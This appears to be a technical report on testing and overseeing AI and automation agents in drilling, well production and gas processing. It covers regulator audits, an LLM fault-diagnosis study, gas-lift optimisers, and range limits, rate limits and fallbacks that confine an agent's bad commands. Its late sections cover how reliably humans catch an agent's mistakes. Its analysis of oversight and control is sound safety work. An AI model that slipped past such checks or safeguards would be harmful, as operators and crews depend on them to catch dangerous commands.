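| Halliburton and ExxonMobil, Guyana | 1 project | "Fully automated" placement | No figure | About 15% faster than planned; 33% less time moving pipe in and out |
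| Halliburton and Eni, Indonesia | 1 | No figure | No figure | More than 15% better efficiency; baseline unclear |
| Halliburton and Equinor, Norway | 2 | Three modes, no shares given | Remote staff checked every decision | Systems exchanged data reliably; no speed figure |

The first row comes from an announcement by SLB (2024). The 99 percent share is high, but it doesn't show where or why people took over for the other 1 percent, which is 26 metres of the 2.6 kilometres. They may have done so for a routine reason or because the system was about to damage something. The share therefore can't be used to tell whether the system handles problems itself or leaves them to the driller.

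JPT's *New Papers Show Automated, Autonomous Drilling Systems Headed in Right Direction* reports the most informative comparison, from SLB's 12-well campaign. After two wells with 85 percent autonomy, SLB challenged human operators to beat the system. The autonomous mode outperformed manual drilling by 48 percent and the advisory mode by 25 percent. If both figures refer to comparable sections, the advisory mode outperformed manual drilling by about 18 percent (1.48 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 1.18). Over a third of the autonomous mode's gain would then have come from advice that a person still had to carry out. A company that is nervous about closed-loop control can get that part of the gain and still require human approval.

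Even so, rock differs between wells and crews improve as a campaign goes on, and JPT doesn't say how SLB allowed for either. Halliburton's Permian paper, which JPT also covers, reports an improvement of more than 80 percent in "overall drilling performance", which JPT doesn't define. Drilling 20 percent faster would cut drilling time by only about 17 percent, so most of the 80 percent has to come from something else.

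JPT's *Halliburton Reports Fully Automated Well Placement Offshore Guyana* describes a closed-loop system that steered the bit inside the reservoir for about 470 metres, using measurements of the surrounding rock. Sekal, a Norwegian automation company, supplied the software that guided drilling and pipe movement. The work finished 15 percent ahead of plan, but planners often allow for delays, so a well drilled by hand might have beaten the plan too.

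A poor baseline can also make a system look better than it is. SLB's *Equinor saves 26 h of rig time with autonomous downhole control technology* reports that a self-steering tool needed 42 percent fewer commands from the surface, the closest figure to an intervention count in any of these accounts. SLB proposed the tool after four wells had underperformed. If those four were the baseline, the next well would probably have looked better after almost any change.

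None of these accounts gives a rate of missed kicks or wrong recommendations. Even 12 wells without a kick would be too few to settle the matter, since the true kick rate could still be as high as 22 percent per well at the 95 percent confidence level. More wells give a better basis for an estimate, and JPT's *Halliburton Acquires Sekal To Expand Drilling Automation Portfolio* reports that crews have drilled more than 1,300 wells with Sekal's software. A record of failures across those wells would be far more useful to an approver than the accompanying claim of "up to 25%" less time per well.

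### What auditors found on Norwegian rigs

Audits by Havtil, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority, fill some of this gap because inspectors went aboard and asked crews how the systems behaved. The systems were mostly conventional automation and physics-based models rather than language-model agents, but the same problems would apply to agents.

Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report of an audit of technology development* (2021) covers the Transocean Enabler, a rig drilling for Equinor. The contract measured the rig owner's performance on speed and on efficient use of the automation. Inspectors saw 28 detailed indicators that timed individual tasks in minutes and seconds. Some crew members said the threshold for taking manual control was high. Figures for the share of time under automatic control therefore call for caution, because on a rig where the use of automation is rewarded,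 a high share may partly reflect that incentive.

The crew were also largely unaware of the risks of switching between automatic and manual modes. The rig had received about 300 software changes, large and small, since the installation. The companies had mostly assessed whether each change worked technically, and for some changes they couldn't show how they had handled the effects on drilling.

On a second rig, the Askepott, inspectors looked at Novos, a system from the supplier NOV that connects other automation to the rig's controls. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022) found that at least eight facilities had adopted Novos before Equinor had properly qualified it. Equinor had counted a factory test for the Johan Sverdrup field as the "first use", although nobody had installed the system there before the wider rollout.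 Equinor also did not carry out the evaluation it had planned after the first three mobile rigs.

Crews on the Askepott often switched to manual mode, either because they doubted the system or because it was too slow to meet their targets. KCA Deutag, the drilling contractor that runs the rig, had listed switching modes as a risk to examine but later cancelled the item. Some programs running inside Novos couldn't raise an alarm on the rig, so if one of them found a dangerous deviation, the driller depended on a phone call from the operations centre on land.

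The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway ordered Equinor to qualify the system by May 2023 and to put temporary protective measures in place before then. Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* reports another order over Novos in December 2025, in which the regulator called its use a serious breach of the rules. An audit of automated drilling at another operator, Vår Energi, also listed technology qualification among three breaches, according to Havtil.

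These audits show that large, experienced companies put automated drilling systems into service without testing whether they are more dangerous than manual drilling. The audits don't show that they are, and report no accident caused by them. *Automation and autonomous systems*, a review for the regulator by Johnsen, Holen and colleagues, concluded that automation has gone better where companies introduced it gradually, for well-defined tasks and together with its users.

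### A test sequence for a drilling agent

Testing can start with recorded data and move to a live well only after the agent has failed safely in a simulator. The numbers and pass marks below are illustrative.

**Testers should replay old wells.** A planning agent plans wells the company has already drilled, with those wells' own records hidden, and engineers compare its draft with the pressures the crew met. Some of the offset wells should have confusingly similar names, and the tester should plant a few wrong mud weights to confirm that the independent check rejects them. For an advisory or control agent, the tester plays back sensor data second by second, including data from wells with kicks, mud losses and stuck pipe, and the agent must not see anything that arrived later. The tester scores it on missed events, false alarms and time to detection.

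Replay has a serious weakness as a test of agents that give advice, because the recorded well responded to what the original driller did. If the agent recommends slowing the pumps but the driller kept them at full speed, the recording cannot show how the well would have responded to the slower pumps.

**A simulator can test how an agent handles faults.** The simulated well responds to the agent's actions, and the tester can introduce faults, ideally with the rig's real control computer connected to the simulated machinery. The company that tested Novos connected real hardware this way, but the tests mostly covered technical functions. Testers therefore need to include drilling faults as well as computing faults.

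| Injected fault | Why it is dangerous | What the agent or rig must do |
|---|---|---|
| The meter for flow out of the well sticks just as a kick starts | The flow looks normal | Notice that the meter and the tank level disagree, and alert the driller |
| Tank readings arrive two minutes late | The agent advises on an old situation | Mark the data as old and withhold advice |
| The system records 10.0-pound mud, but the well contains 9.7 | The calculated pressure is 156 psi too high | Treat flow with the pumps off as a kick, whatever the calculation gives |
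| One pressure reading jumps by 500 psi | A sudden response could harm a healthy well | Check other readings before making a large change |
| The agent loses its connection while the pipe is moving | Nobody is in control | The rig enters safe mode without the agent's help |

Testers should also combine the faults in pairs. A blocked annulus together with a lost connection, for example, would test whether safe mode selects the right response. Each fault or pair needs many runs with different depths and timings. If the agent handles 59 varied runs without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 20 runs like those. Showing with the same confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 100 takes about 300 runs without a failure.

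In some runs, real drillers should be handed the controls at awkward moments. Testers should record how long the drillers take to understand what the well is doing and whether their first action is right. Crews in the study by Holen and colleagues asked for this kind of simulator practice at the limits of the automation, so the same sessions can serve as training.

The team should drill one supervised well, choosing a section with a wide pressure window that the crew could easily drill by hand. The two-well Norwegian pilot that Whitfield describes is a useful model. The orchestrator first ran in shadow mode, where the driller didn't see its recommendations. Then the driller approved each change. Finally, the system sent its settings straight to the rig, and the driller could take back control at any time. Because remote operators verified each decision, the pilot is good evidence that the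 connections work but weaker evidence of what happens when nobody checks the decisions.

Before the trial starts, the company should write down what will end it, such as any breach of a pressure limit or any failure to enter safe mode. It should log every intervention and the reason for it, including those that proved unnecessary.

A supervised well can also provide the fair comparison that the published results lack. Crews drill in stands, lengths of two or three joined pipes. Before each group of stands, the team can randomly choose whether the crew drills it manually, with the software's advice or under automatic control. The rock, the rig and the people stay nearly the same across the three modes, so a difference in speed or in the number of interventions is much more likely to come from the software.

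## Checking agents that watch wells or adjust production

A finished well may produce for decades with no staff on site. Its sensors send pressures, temperatures and flow rates to a control room, where a few people watch many wells. Some AI agents help them diagnose faults, and others change a well's settings. A wrong diagnosis can lead a crew to treat the wrong fault, and a wrong setting can cut production or push equipment toward its limits.

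These agents are in one way easier to test than drilling agents, because a producing well runs under similar conditions for months and a company can compare the well's output with and without the agent.

### Naming a fault from four sensors

In *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells*, Lopes, Vieira and colleagues tested Qwen3.5, a general-purpose language model with no extra training on well data. They tested it on 3W, a large public collection of labelled faults in producing oil wells.

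Software took pressure and temperature readings from a gauge deep in the well and another near the wellhead, then calculated how each reading changed when the fault began. It gave the model the size, direction and speed of each change instead of the raw readings, along with a profile of how each known fault usually looks. When a downhole safety valve closes by itself, for example, the pressure usually rises at the deep gauge and falls at the wellhead.

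The three tests covered 989 segments of well data, mostly from real wells, with simulated data added for the rare faults. In the first test, the model chose among nine faults for each of 191 segments. Its first choice was right 35.1 percent of the time, and its top three choices included the right answer 63.9 percent of the time. Random guessing would score about 11 and 33 percent.

| Fault | Segments | First choice right | Right answer in top three |
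|---|---|---|---|
| Safety valve closes by itself | 22 | 86.4% | 100% |
| Sudden restriction in the production choke | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Mineral scale in the production choke | 36 | 38.9% | 83.3% |
| Sudden rise in water and sediment | 15 | 26.7% | 53.3% |
| Rapid loss of productivity | 15 | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| Hydrate (an ice-like solid) in the production line | 15 | 26.7% | 60.0% |
| Severe slugging (liquid and gas arrive in bursts) | 32 | 18.8% | 53.1% |
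| Unstable flow | 27 | 18.5% | 37.0% |
| Hydrate in the service line | 14 | 7.1% | 42.9% |

Some of the weak scores come from the labels. Unstable flow and lost productivity are symptoms that several other faults can cause, so an answer scored as wrong may name a plausible cause. Lopes and colleagues suggest treating the top three answers for these classes as a list of possibilities to investigate. Hydrates in the service line, by contrast, are hard to identify because their readings vary so much that the usual profile fits few of them.

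Another test hid some of the fault profiles to see whether the model would recognise those faults as new. It did so for 548 of 611 segments, or 89.7 percent. But all 611 segments came from hidden faults, so a program that always answered "new" would have scored 100 percent. A buyer also needs to know how often the model calls a familiar fault new, which the paper doesn't report.

The deep gauges also stopped working at the start of many of these faults, so the model may have detected missing data rather than the fault itself, as Lopes and colleagues acknowledge. They plan to repeat the test on segments with working gauges. The model's names for new faults were useful in some classes but not in others. It correctly flagged 51 cases of rising water and sediment as new but gave each a different name, so an engineer sorting by name wouldn't see that they belonged together.

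### What a second opinion is worth

In this design, the language model checks the diagnoses of a trained classifier. Lopes and colleagues tested the model on 149 correct diagnoses and 38 wrong ones. It accepted 100 of the correct diagnoses and 10 of the wrong ones.

The precision is the share of accepted diagnoses that were correct:

100 / (100 + 10) = 0.91

That sounds reassuring, but about 80 percent of the diagnoses were correct before the model saw them. In daily use the share could be very different. Suppose a company's detector is right 95 percent of the time and makes 1,000 diagnoses, of which 950 are correct and 50 are wrong. If the agent performs as it did in the test:

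- it accepts about 638 correct diagnoses and 13 wrong ones, so 98 percent of its acceptances are sound;
- it rejects about 312 correct diagnoses and 37 wrong ones, so 89 percent of its rejections are false alarms.

An engineer who sees a diagnosis rejected should therefore still expect it to be right. Dropping every rejected diagnosis would make the whole system much worse than the detector alone.

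The agent could still help engineers decide which diagnoses to check. An engineer who reviewed all 349 rejected diagnoses would find about 37 of the 50 errors, compared with about 17 if they reviewed 349 diagnoses chosen at random. Whether the review is worth the time depends on how much an undetected error costs.

If *r* is the share of the detector's diagnoses that are right, then

precision = 0.67*r* / (0.67*r* + 0.26(1 − *r*)).

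Here 0.67 is the share of correct diagnoses the agent accepts (100 of 149), and 0.26 is the share of wrong ones it accepts (10 of 38). The next table uses the same agent and changes only the detector.

| Detector's diagnoses that are right | Agent's acceptances that are right | Agent's rejections that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 31% |
| 80%, about the mix in the test | 91% | 64% |
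| 95% | 98% | 89% |

A supplier could therefore raise the reported precision without improving the agent, by putting fewer wrong diagnoses in the test. With 99 correct diagnoses for each wrong one, the precision would be above 99 percent. Buyers should ask for the two acceptance rates and calculate the precision for their own detector.

The 26 percent rate may also be too favourable, because the wrong diagnoses in the test were probably easy to reject. Lopes and colleagues picked each one at random from the other faults, which they describe as a conservative test of the agent's ability to reject errors. But a real detector tends to confuse faults that look alike, and those mistakes should be harder for the agent to spot. A company can test this by collecting its detector's actual mistakes and mixing them with correct diagnoses.

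Results also varied greatly between faults. The agent accepted 95 percent of correct diagnoses when the fault was a closed safety valve, but only 29 percent when it was a hydrate in the service line. A company might use the agent's judgment on closed safety valves but ignore it on hydrates.

Lopes and colleagues ran each case only once and didn't compare the language model with a simpler program using the same measurements, so the study can't show how much the language model adds. No expert checked the model's recommended actions. Operators should treat them as suggestions and follow their company's procedure, since advice that suits a closed valve may do nothing for a hydrate.

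### Gas lift and the 30 percent saving

Many agents that adjust wells work on gas lift, which operators use when the reservoir pressure is too low to push enough oil to the surface. Oil flows up a pipe called the tubing, and the operator injects gas into it through a valve from the annulus, the space around the tubing. The mixture of oil and gas is lighter than the oil alone, so it presses down less on the bottom of the well and more oil flows in from the rock.

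Injecting more gas raises a well's production only up to a point. Miao, Vendetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Machine-Learning-Based Gas Lift Optimization Workflow for Unconventional Fields* that at high injection rates, friction in the tubing cancels the benefit and production falls. The best rate also changes as the well ages.

An invented well shows why a saving in lift gas is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose its production is

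oil = 500 + 400*g* − 100*g*²

barrels a day, where *g* is the lift gas in millions of cubic feet a day. Production peaks at 900 barrels when *g* is 2. The table shows what happens if the operator uses 30 percent less gas from three different starting points.

| Lift gas before | Lift gas after | Oil before | Oil after | Change in oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 1.82 | 864 | 897 | +4% |
| 2.0 | 1.40 | 900 | 864 | −4% |
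| 1.4 | 0.98 | 864 | 796 | −8% |

The same gas saving can therefore mean that an agent cut waste or that it reduced oil production. A small loss of oil can still be worthwhile, because compressing gas costs money. According to *Persistently Exciting Online Feedback Optimization Controller with Minimal Perturbations* (2025), profit is highest at the gas rate where the value of a little more oil equals the cost of the extra gas. If several wells share too little gas for all of them to reach that rate, the operator should divide it so that moving gas from one well to another would not raise profit.

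RoboWell, developed by AIQ, Halliburton and ADNOC, controls production by automatically adjusting gas injection rates. Its cloud-based models use live data from the wells, and the system is meant to keep each well's flow within a set operating range. Its makers call it "autonomous well control", which can mislead drillers, who use "well control" to mean preventing and handling kicks.

Halliburton (2023) announced the launch at ADNOC's North East Bab field and reported initial results of 30 percent less lift gas and 50 percent fewer "well movements", a term it didn't define. The announcement doesn't give a baseline period, the number of wells or a production figure.

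Later accounts repeat the figure but don't fill those gaps. When ADNOC introduced RoboWell at 10 wells in the offshore Nasr field, AIQ's chief executive cited "up to 30% optimization" of lift gas and an increase of up to 5 percent in "operating efficiency", according to JPT's *ADNOC Deploys AIQ's RoboWell for Offshore Operations*. Khan (2025), an AIQ executive, gave the 5 percent as an increase in well production in *Autonomous capabilities provide offshore operations with a new lease of life*, which would be a different and much more valuable gain. He also wrote that hundreds of wells were using the system. Alzaabi, in *AI at the Helm*, lists the 30 percent among "documented results", but the figure appears to come from the companies' own announcements.

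The saving may well be real. To judge it, an approver needs to know what stayed constant while the gas use fell:

- **Oil production.** Did the wells produce as much oil as they would have with the old settings?
- **The wells.** North East Bab has wells that flow naturally as well as wells on gas lift. Did the company compare the same wells before and after?
- **The gas supply.** A compressor breakdown would also cut gas use.
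- **The starting settings.** Had engineers adjusted the wells recently, or had nobody looked at them for years?

ADNOC also credits RoboWell with better well integrity and less human error. Those claims need separate evidence, such as the number of integrity problems per well-year before and after RoboWell was introduced, because using less gas doesn't show that a well is safer.

### How much human approval costs

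ExxonMobil ran closed-loop gas-lift software on more than 1,300 wells in the Permian Basin, according to JPT's *Unsung Hero*. The software tries several gas injection rates on a well, measures production at each, estimates the best rate and sets it remotely. For the first three months of the test, someone in the field had to approve each change, and production rose by an average of 1.87 percent. For the next three months, the software approved most changes automatically, and the average gain was about 2.2 percent.

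If the figures are taken at face value, the company got about 85 percent of the benefit (1.87 ÷ 2.2) while a person still approved every change. Requiring approval may have reduced the benefit by less than the remaining 15 percent, because the automatic stage came second and the software improves its settings over repeated tests. However, approving changes on so many wells takes a lot of work, which was a main reason for automating it.

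Vital Energy did something similar with electric pumps in its wells. JPT reports that production the next day rose 1.8 times as much when staff accepted the software's recommendations as when they rejected or contradicted them. This doesn't prove that the rejected recommendations were good, because engineers may have rejected them mainly on wells already in trouble, where any setting would have given poor results. Next-day production is also a short test for a pump, since running it harder may produce more oil the next day but wear it out sooner. Vital reported that its pumps lasted longer, but didn't credit the software with all of the improvement.

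In the Bakken, another US oilfield, ExxonMobil kept people in charge because several wells share a compressor, and changing the gas rate can cause it to break down, stopping the whole group for days. Miao and colleagues built a model that recommends rates each week for more than 200 wells, and engineers decide whether a change is worth the risk. At the time of their report, they judged that 84 percent of the wells were close enough to their best settings to leave alone.

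The Bakken optimiser accounts for the compressor's capacity but not its chance of breaking down. Suppose a change would add 20 barrels a day for 30 days, or 600 barrels in total, but could break a compressor serving five wells that each produce 400 barrels a day. A three-day stoppage would lose 6,000 barrels, so the change is worthwhile only if the chance of a breakdown is below 10 percent. Connecting the optimiser directly to the wells would remove the engineers who now make that judgement.

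Miao and colleagues report an average gain of about 7 percent at wells where engineers followed the recommendations. They describe no comparison group, and their model's typical error was 58 barrels of liquid a day on recent data. At a well producing 400 barrels a day, a 7 percent gain is 28 barrels, about half that error, so a week of results from one well is weak evidence. A company could measure the effect more reliably by choosing at random which wells change first and leaving the others on their old settings for a few months.

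### Closed-loop control in a gas plant

The agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant have more authority than the Bakken system because they change settings without human approval. In the unit they control, a liquid amine absorbs acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, and steam then drives the gases out so the plant can reuse the amine. Using less amine and steam saves money, but using too little leaves acid gas in the product.

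Yokogawa reports savings of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam. As with RoboWell's saving in lift gas, these figures need a like-for-like comparison, in which the plant treated a similar amount of gas, with similar acid content, to the same purity. Yokogawa says the process also became more stable and operators stepped in far less often, even as outdoor conditions changed, but it gives no numbers for either.

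An earlier use of the same learning method has a longer record. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, had formally adopted the controller after it ran a distillation column for almost a year by operating two valves. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* adds that a new version of the model took over after a maintenance shutdown.

In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura says the company looked for a process that had useful data and still needed frequent action by operators. It didn't want to replace conventional controllers that already worked well. This is a sensible rule for oil and gas plants too, because replacing a controller that already works adds risk for little gain.

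According to Chemical Processing, before a controller of this kind is used in a plant, it learns in a simulator over about 30 trials. The team then tests it on past operating data and on live data from the process, and the plant's technical staff check that it works correctly with the safety and alarm systems. A year of operation after these checks is good evidence that the controller works on one column and two valves, but each new plant needs its own tests because its equipment and faults will differ.

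### Language-model agents that respond to faults

Fadhili's agents use reinforcement learning and handle a narrow task. Vyas, Gill and colleagues tested whether language models could do a broader job, which is to choose a safe response when equipment fails. In *From Detection to Action*, they describe a system that works in this order:

1. A monitoring agent, which doesn't use a language model, detects the fault.
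2. A planning agent uses a language model to choose which operating state the plant should move to.
3. An action agent uses a language model to turn that plan into commands, such as new set points or pumps to switch on.
4. A simulation agent tries the commands on a model of the plant with the same fault.
5. A validation agent applies fixed rules to the simulated result and approves or rejects the commands.
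6. If it rejects them, a further agent explains what failed and asks for another attempt. After too many attempts, a fallback takes control.

The planning and action agents get their information about the plant from a database that records how the equipment connects, which states are allowed and what each device may do.

The researchers tested the system on two simulated plants. In a mixing unit with four tanks, the agents switched pumps and valves on or off. In a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket, they changed set points for temperature, liquid level and inflow. Neither plant is an oil and gas facility, but both have pumps, valves and sensors that can fail in familiar ways. The researchers ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models, which are now several generations old.

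| Plant and fault | Successes with GPT-4.1-mini | Successes with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: pump failure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: clogging | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
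| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The paper reports totals of 60 of 60 and 51 of 60 for the mixing unit, which appear to include ten runs without a fault. The scores for runs with a fault are 50 of 50 and 41 of 50. On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, which does not rule out a true success rate below 80 percent.

In the reactor tests, the researchers counted a run as a failure whenever the fallback took over, even if the plant stayed safe. This is the right way to score the agent, because a company that counted only accidents would credit the agent for runs that the fallback had kept safe.

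The failures show how a model can misuse correct information. When the mixing unit's pump was weakened, GPT-4o-mini switched on every device the plan needed but often switched on the damaged pump too. Of the 184 devices it activated, 71 should have stayed off. Vyas and colleagues suggest limiting the action agent to the devices in the chosen plan, which fixed code could enforce.

The approach also has the advantage that the agent can adjust more than the cooling valve. When the reactor's cooling surface became fouled, opening the valve fully was no longer enough. In the paper's example, the agent reduced the inflow, which gave up some production but generated less heat. A simple controller for the cooling valve would have kept signalling for more cooling.

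A company could use such a system only where it responds quickly enough. Reactor runs with GPT-4.1-mini took 52 seconds on average, including database searches, simulation and repeat attempts. In the earlier example of a separator, an alarm sounds at 60 bar and an automatic trip closes the inlet at 70 bar. If the pressure rises by 1 bar every ten seconds, the trip acts 100 seconds after the alarm, so an agent that takes 52 seconds leaves 48 for its commands to work. If the pressure rises by 1 bar every four seconds, the trip, which must never wait for the agent, acts after 40 seconds, before the agent has finished.

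The study's largest gap is that Vyas and colleagues assume the monitoring software has already identified the fault correctly. The language model tested on 3W got its first choice right only about a third of the time. A wrong diagnosis would also make the simulation wrong. Suppose a reactor is overheating because its cooling valve is stuck, but the monitor reports a fouled surface. The agent commands the valve to open further. The simulated valve opens, the simulated reactor cools, and the validation agent approves a command that can't work in the real plant.

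### Confining a bad command

An approver should assume that an agent will sometimes send a bad command, and should find out what would stop it. A company can use the limits on range and rate of change described earlier, a simulator check like the one Vyas and colleagues tested, and a fallback controller.

The invented gas-lift well currently receives 1.8 million cubic feet of gas a day. The control system accepts settings from 1.0 to 2.0 million and lets the setting change by no more than 0.1 million a day. If it rejects a command or loses contact with the agent, it keeps the last accepted setting.

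| Problem | Range limit | Rate limit | Simulator check | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent requests 18 instead of 1.8 | Rejects it | Would prevent the jump | Should reject it | Keeps 1.8 |
| The agent requests 1.2 for no good reason | Accepts it | Spreads the change over six days | Rejects it if the model of the well is accurate | Doesn't act |
| Ten wells each request 0.1 more, but their compressor can supply only 0.5 more in total | Accepts them | Accepts them | Rejects them only if it models all the wells and the compressor together | Acts only after something goes wrong |
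| A faulty production meter makes a bad setting look good | Accepts the setting | Slows the change | May accept it, because it starts from the same reading | Doesn't act while the reading looks normal |
| The agent loses its connection | No command to check | No command to check | No command to check | Keeps the last setting |

The second row shows both the value and the weakness of a rate limit. At a setting of 1.8, the well produces 896 barrels a day. If the setting moved straight to 1.2 and the well responded at once, production would fall to 836, a loss of 360 barrels over six days. The rate limit cuts that loss to about 175 barrels. But the loss on the first day is only five barrels, which nobody would notice in normal variation. A further rule can help, such as requiring a person's approval before the setting moves more than 0.3 from the last value an engineer approved. The agent would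 then have to stop at 1.5, where the loss is 21 barrels a day.

A rate limit can also delay a correct response. If a compressor fails, the wells may need to change faster than the limit allows, so the ordinary control system should handle that response. The third row needs a limit on the total gas as well as on the gas to each well.

*Closed-loop optimization improves Permian gas lift*, by Ogden-Swift and Oram of the supplier ORTOmation, describes a practical version of these protections on five wells in the Delaware Basin. Engineers began with limits close to the existing settings and allowed only small changes. As they gained confidence, they widened the limits and allowed larger changes. The software also had to avoid sending gas to the flare. It paused if a measurement was bad, a controller was in the wrong mode, or the total lift gas fell so low that the compressor had probably stopped.

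The wells' use of lift gas fell 44 percent after several weeks, from about 4.7 to 2.64 million cubic feet a day. This is another supplier's before-and-after result, and the article bases its claim that production rose on its charts, without giving an amount. The gas saving is more convincing because gas use rose when the team switched the software off on one well and adjusted that well by hand, then fell again when they switched the software back on.

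Fallback controllers should be designed as carefully as limits. A controller that keeps the last setting when the agent loses its connection may be holding a bad command that passed the checks an hour earlier. Returning to a preset value avoids this, but a value chosen two years ago may no longer suit the well. For equipment where neither option is safe for long, the fallback should move toward a controlled shutdown.

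The fallback has to work without the agent, as safe mode does on a rig. In an account of SLB's production systems published by JPT, devices at the wells ran the control loop locally, so they could keep working when the cloud connection failed. RoboWell's models run in the cloud, so a buyer should ask what each well does when the connection drops and how long it can safely continue.

Restarting an agent can also undo an operator's change. If an operator lowers the lift gas set point from 1.8 to 1.5 while the agent is off, an agent that still has the old value stored may change it back. In the Delaware Basin trial, a paused agent kept tracking the current set point, so it could resume from there.

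Testers can send each bad command in the table directly to the control system instead of waiting for the agent to make the mistake. They can do this first on a simulator and then, for the harmless cases, on one well with an engineer watching. They should also feed in a believable but wrong meter reading and disconnect the agent halfway through a change. For each case, the company should write down beforehand which protection should act, how soon, and what setting the well should end up with.

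## Making human oversight work

Most of the protections described so far depend on a person, such as an engineer who accepts the input deck, a driller who takes back the controls, or an operator who disconnects the agent. Havtil has found that many companies rely on people to monitor an AI system constantly and step in if it fails, but make too little use of research on what people can and can't do.

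Lootz and colleagues often heard developers, managers and sales staff say that a human in the loop would keep their system safe. The projects made little use of specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and frequently left out the workers' safety representatives. The inspectors also found that the projects did too little to assess workload and whether users would trust the system too much or too little.

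### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor can prevent harm only if they notice the problem, understand it, have the time and authority to intervene, and can run the operation without the agent. This list is based on the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which covers whether supervisors get the right information, can detect and interpret the warning signs, are able to act, and have an effective action available.

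Suppose an agent adjusts the pressure in the invented separator described earlier, and its pressure sensor sticks at a low reading. The operator can notice this early only if the screen also shows a reading from a second sensor, and then has to work out which sensor is wrong. The operator also needs permission to disconnect the agent without phoning an engineer first, and enough recent practice to control the pressure by hand.

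Time is the easiest condition to check. If the pressure rises by 1 bar every ten seconds, as in the earlier example, an operator whose alarm has its own sensor has 100 seconds before the automatic trip. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) gives two benchmarks. EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarms, treats six high-priority alarms an hour as manageable, which allows ten minutes for each. The pilots who landed a disabled airliner on the Hudson River took two minutes to decide what to do, which Johnsen and Park consider an exceptional minimum.

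The ten-minute figure comes from a limit on workload, so it is only a rough guide to how fast people react. Even so, an approver should not count an operator who has 100 seconds as a layer of protection, and should rely on the trip instead. If the pressure rose by 1 bar a minute, the operator would have ten minutes and could reasonably be counted.

Supervisors who are busy with another task lose some of the time they have to intervene. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reports that in research on automated vehicles, people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over.

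Existing alarms can also make a new problem harder to notice. Johnsen and Park report that when Norway's regulator audited alarm systems in 2021 and 2022, only one installation received no remarks. A researcher told Drilling Contractor (2018) that drillers get so many alarms that "they just start ignoring them". An agent that adds its own alerts could leave the driller worse informed.

### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

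Some of the most direct evidence on human oversight comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that automatic checks flagged, and in two it had a silent defect that passed the checks. The researchers had told all the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

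The participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79 percent), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An engineer who receives a reservoir model that ran without errors is in a similar position, because the model has passed the obvious check and its remaining mistakes look plausible.

Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results suggest choosing supervisors for their knowledge of wells, even if they have rarely used an agent.

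People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent checking.

The study also suggests that alertness may fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. However, those 11 cases came from just six people, and overall the participants did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure (39 and 40 percent), so the fading is only a possibility to test. If it also happens on a rig, a driller who has just seen the agent fail would be more careful for the next decision or two, but not for the rest of the shift.

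Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Its size varies with the people and the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample of the general public with one from the US Military Academy at West Point, and found that people switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of cases in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. A rig display can encourage drillers to accept advice in the same way if accepting it takes one button press but rejecting it requires a typed reason.

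Experts may do better than these results suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Of the nine that found it, five used paid online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it, and the three that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. Drillers and reservoir engineers are experts, so the programming result may be too pessimistic for them. But expertise doesn't guarantee good judgment, since experienced people at Macondo dismissed a correct warning.

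Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), cited by Gaube and colleagues, compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Similarly, a driller who has hardly drilled by hand for months may be less able to take over from an agent.

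None of these experiments took place in a petroleum setting. Research on rigs has mostly examined drillers' attention and awareness:

- An eye-tracking study followed drillers on a working onshore rig. Drilling Contractor's *Eye-tracking study shows trends in drillers’ task engagement and loads* reports significant differences from simulated drilling, partly because real drillers also use physical cues outside the screens.
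- *Staying in the zone* draws on interviews with 18 experienced drilling personnel and 24 hours of observation.
- *Situational Awareness Measurement In A Simulation-based Training Framework* tested 13 engineering students in a well control simulator.

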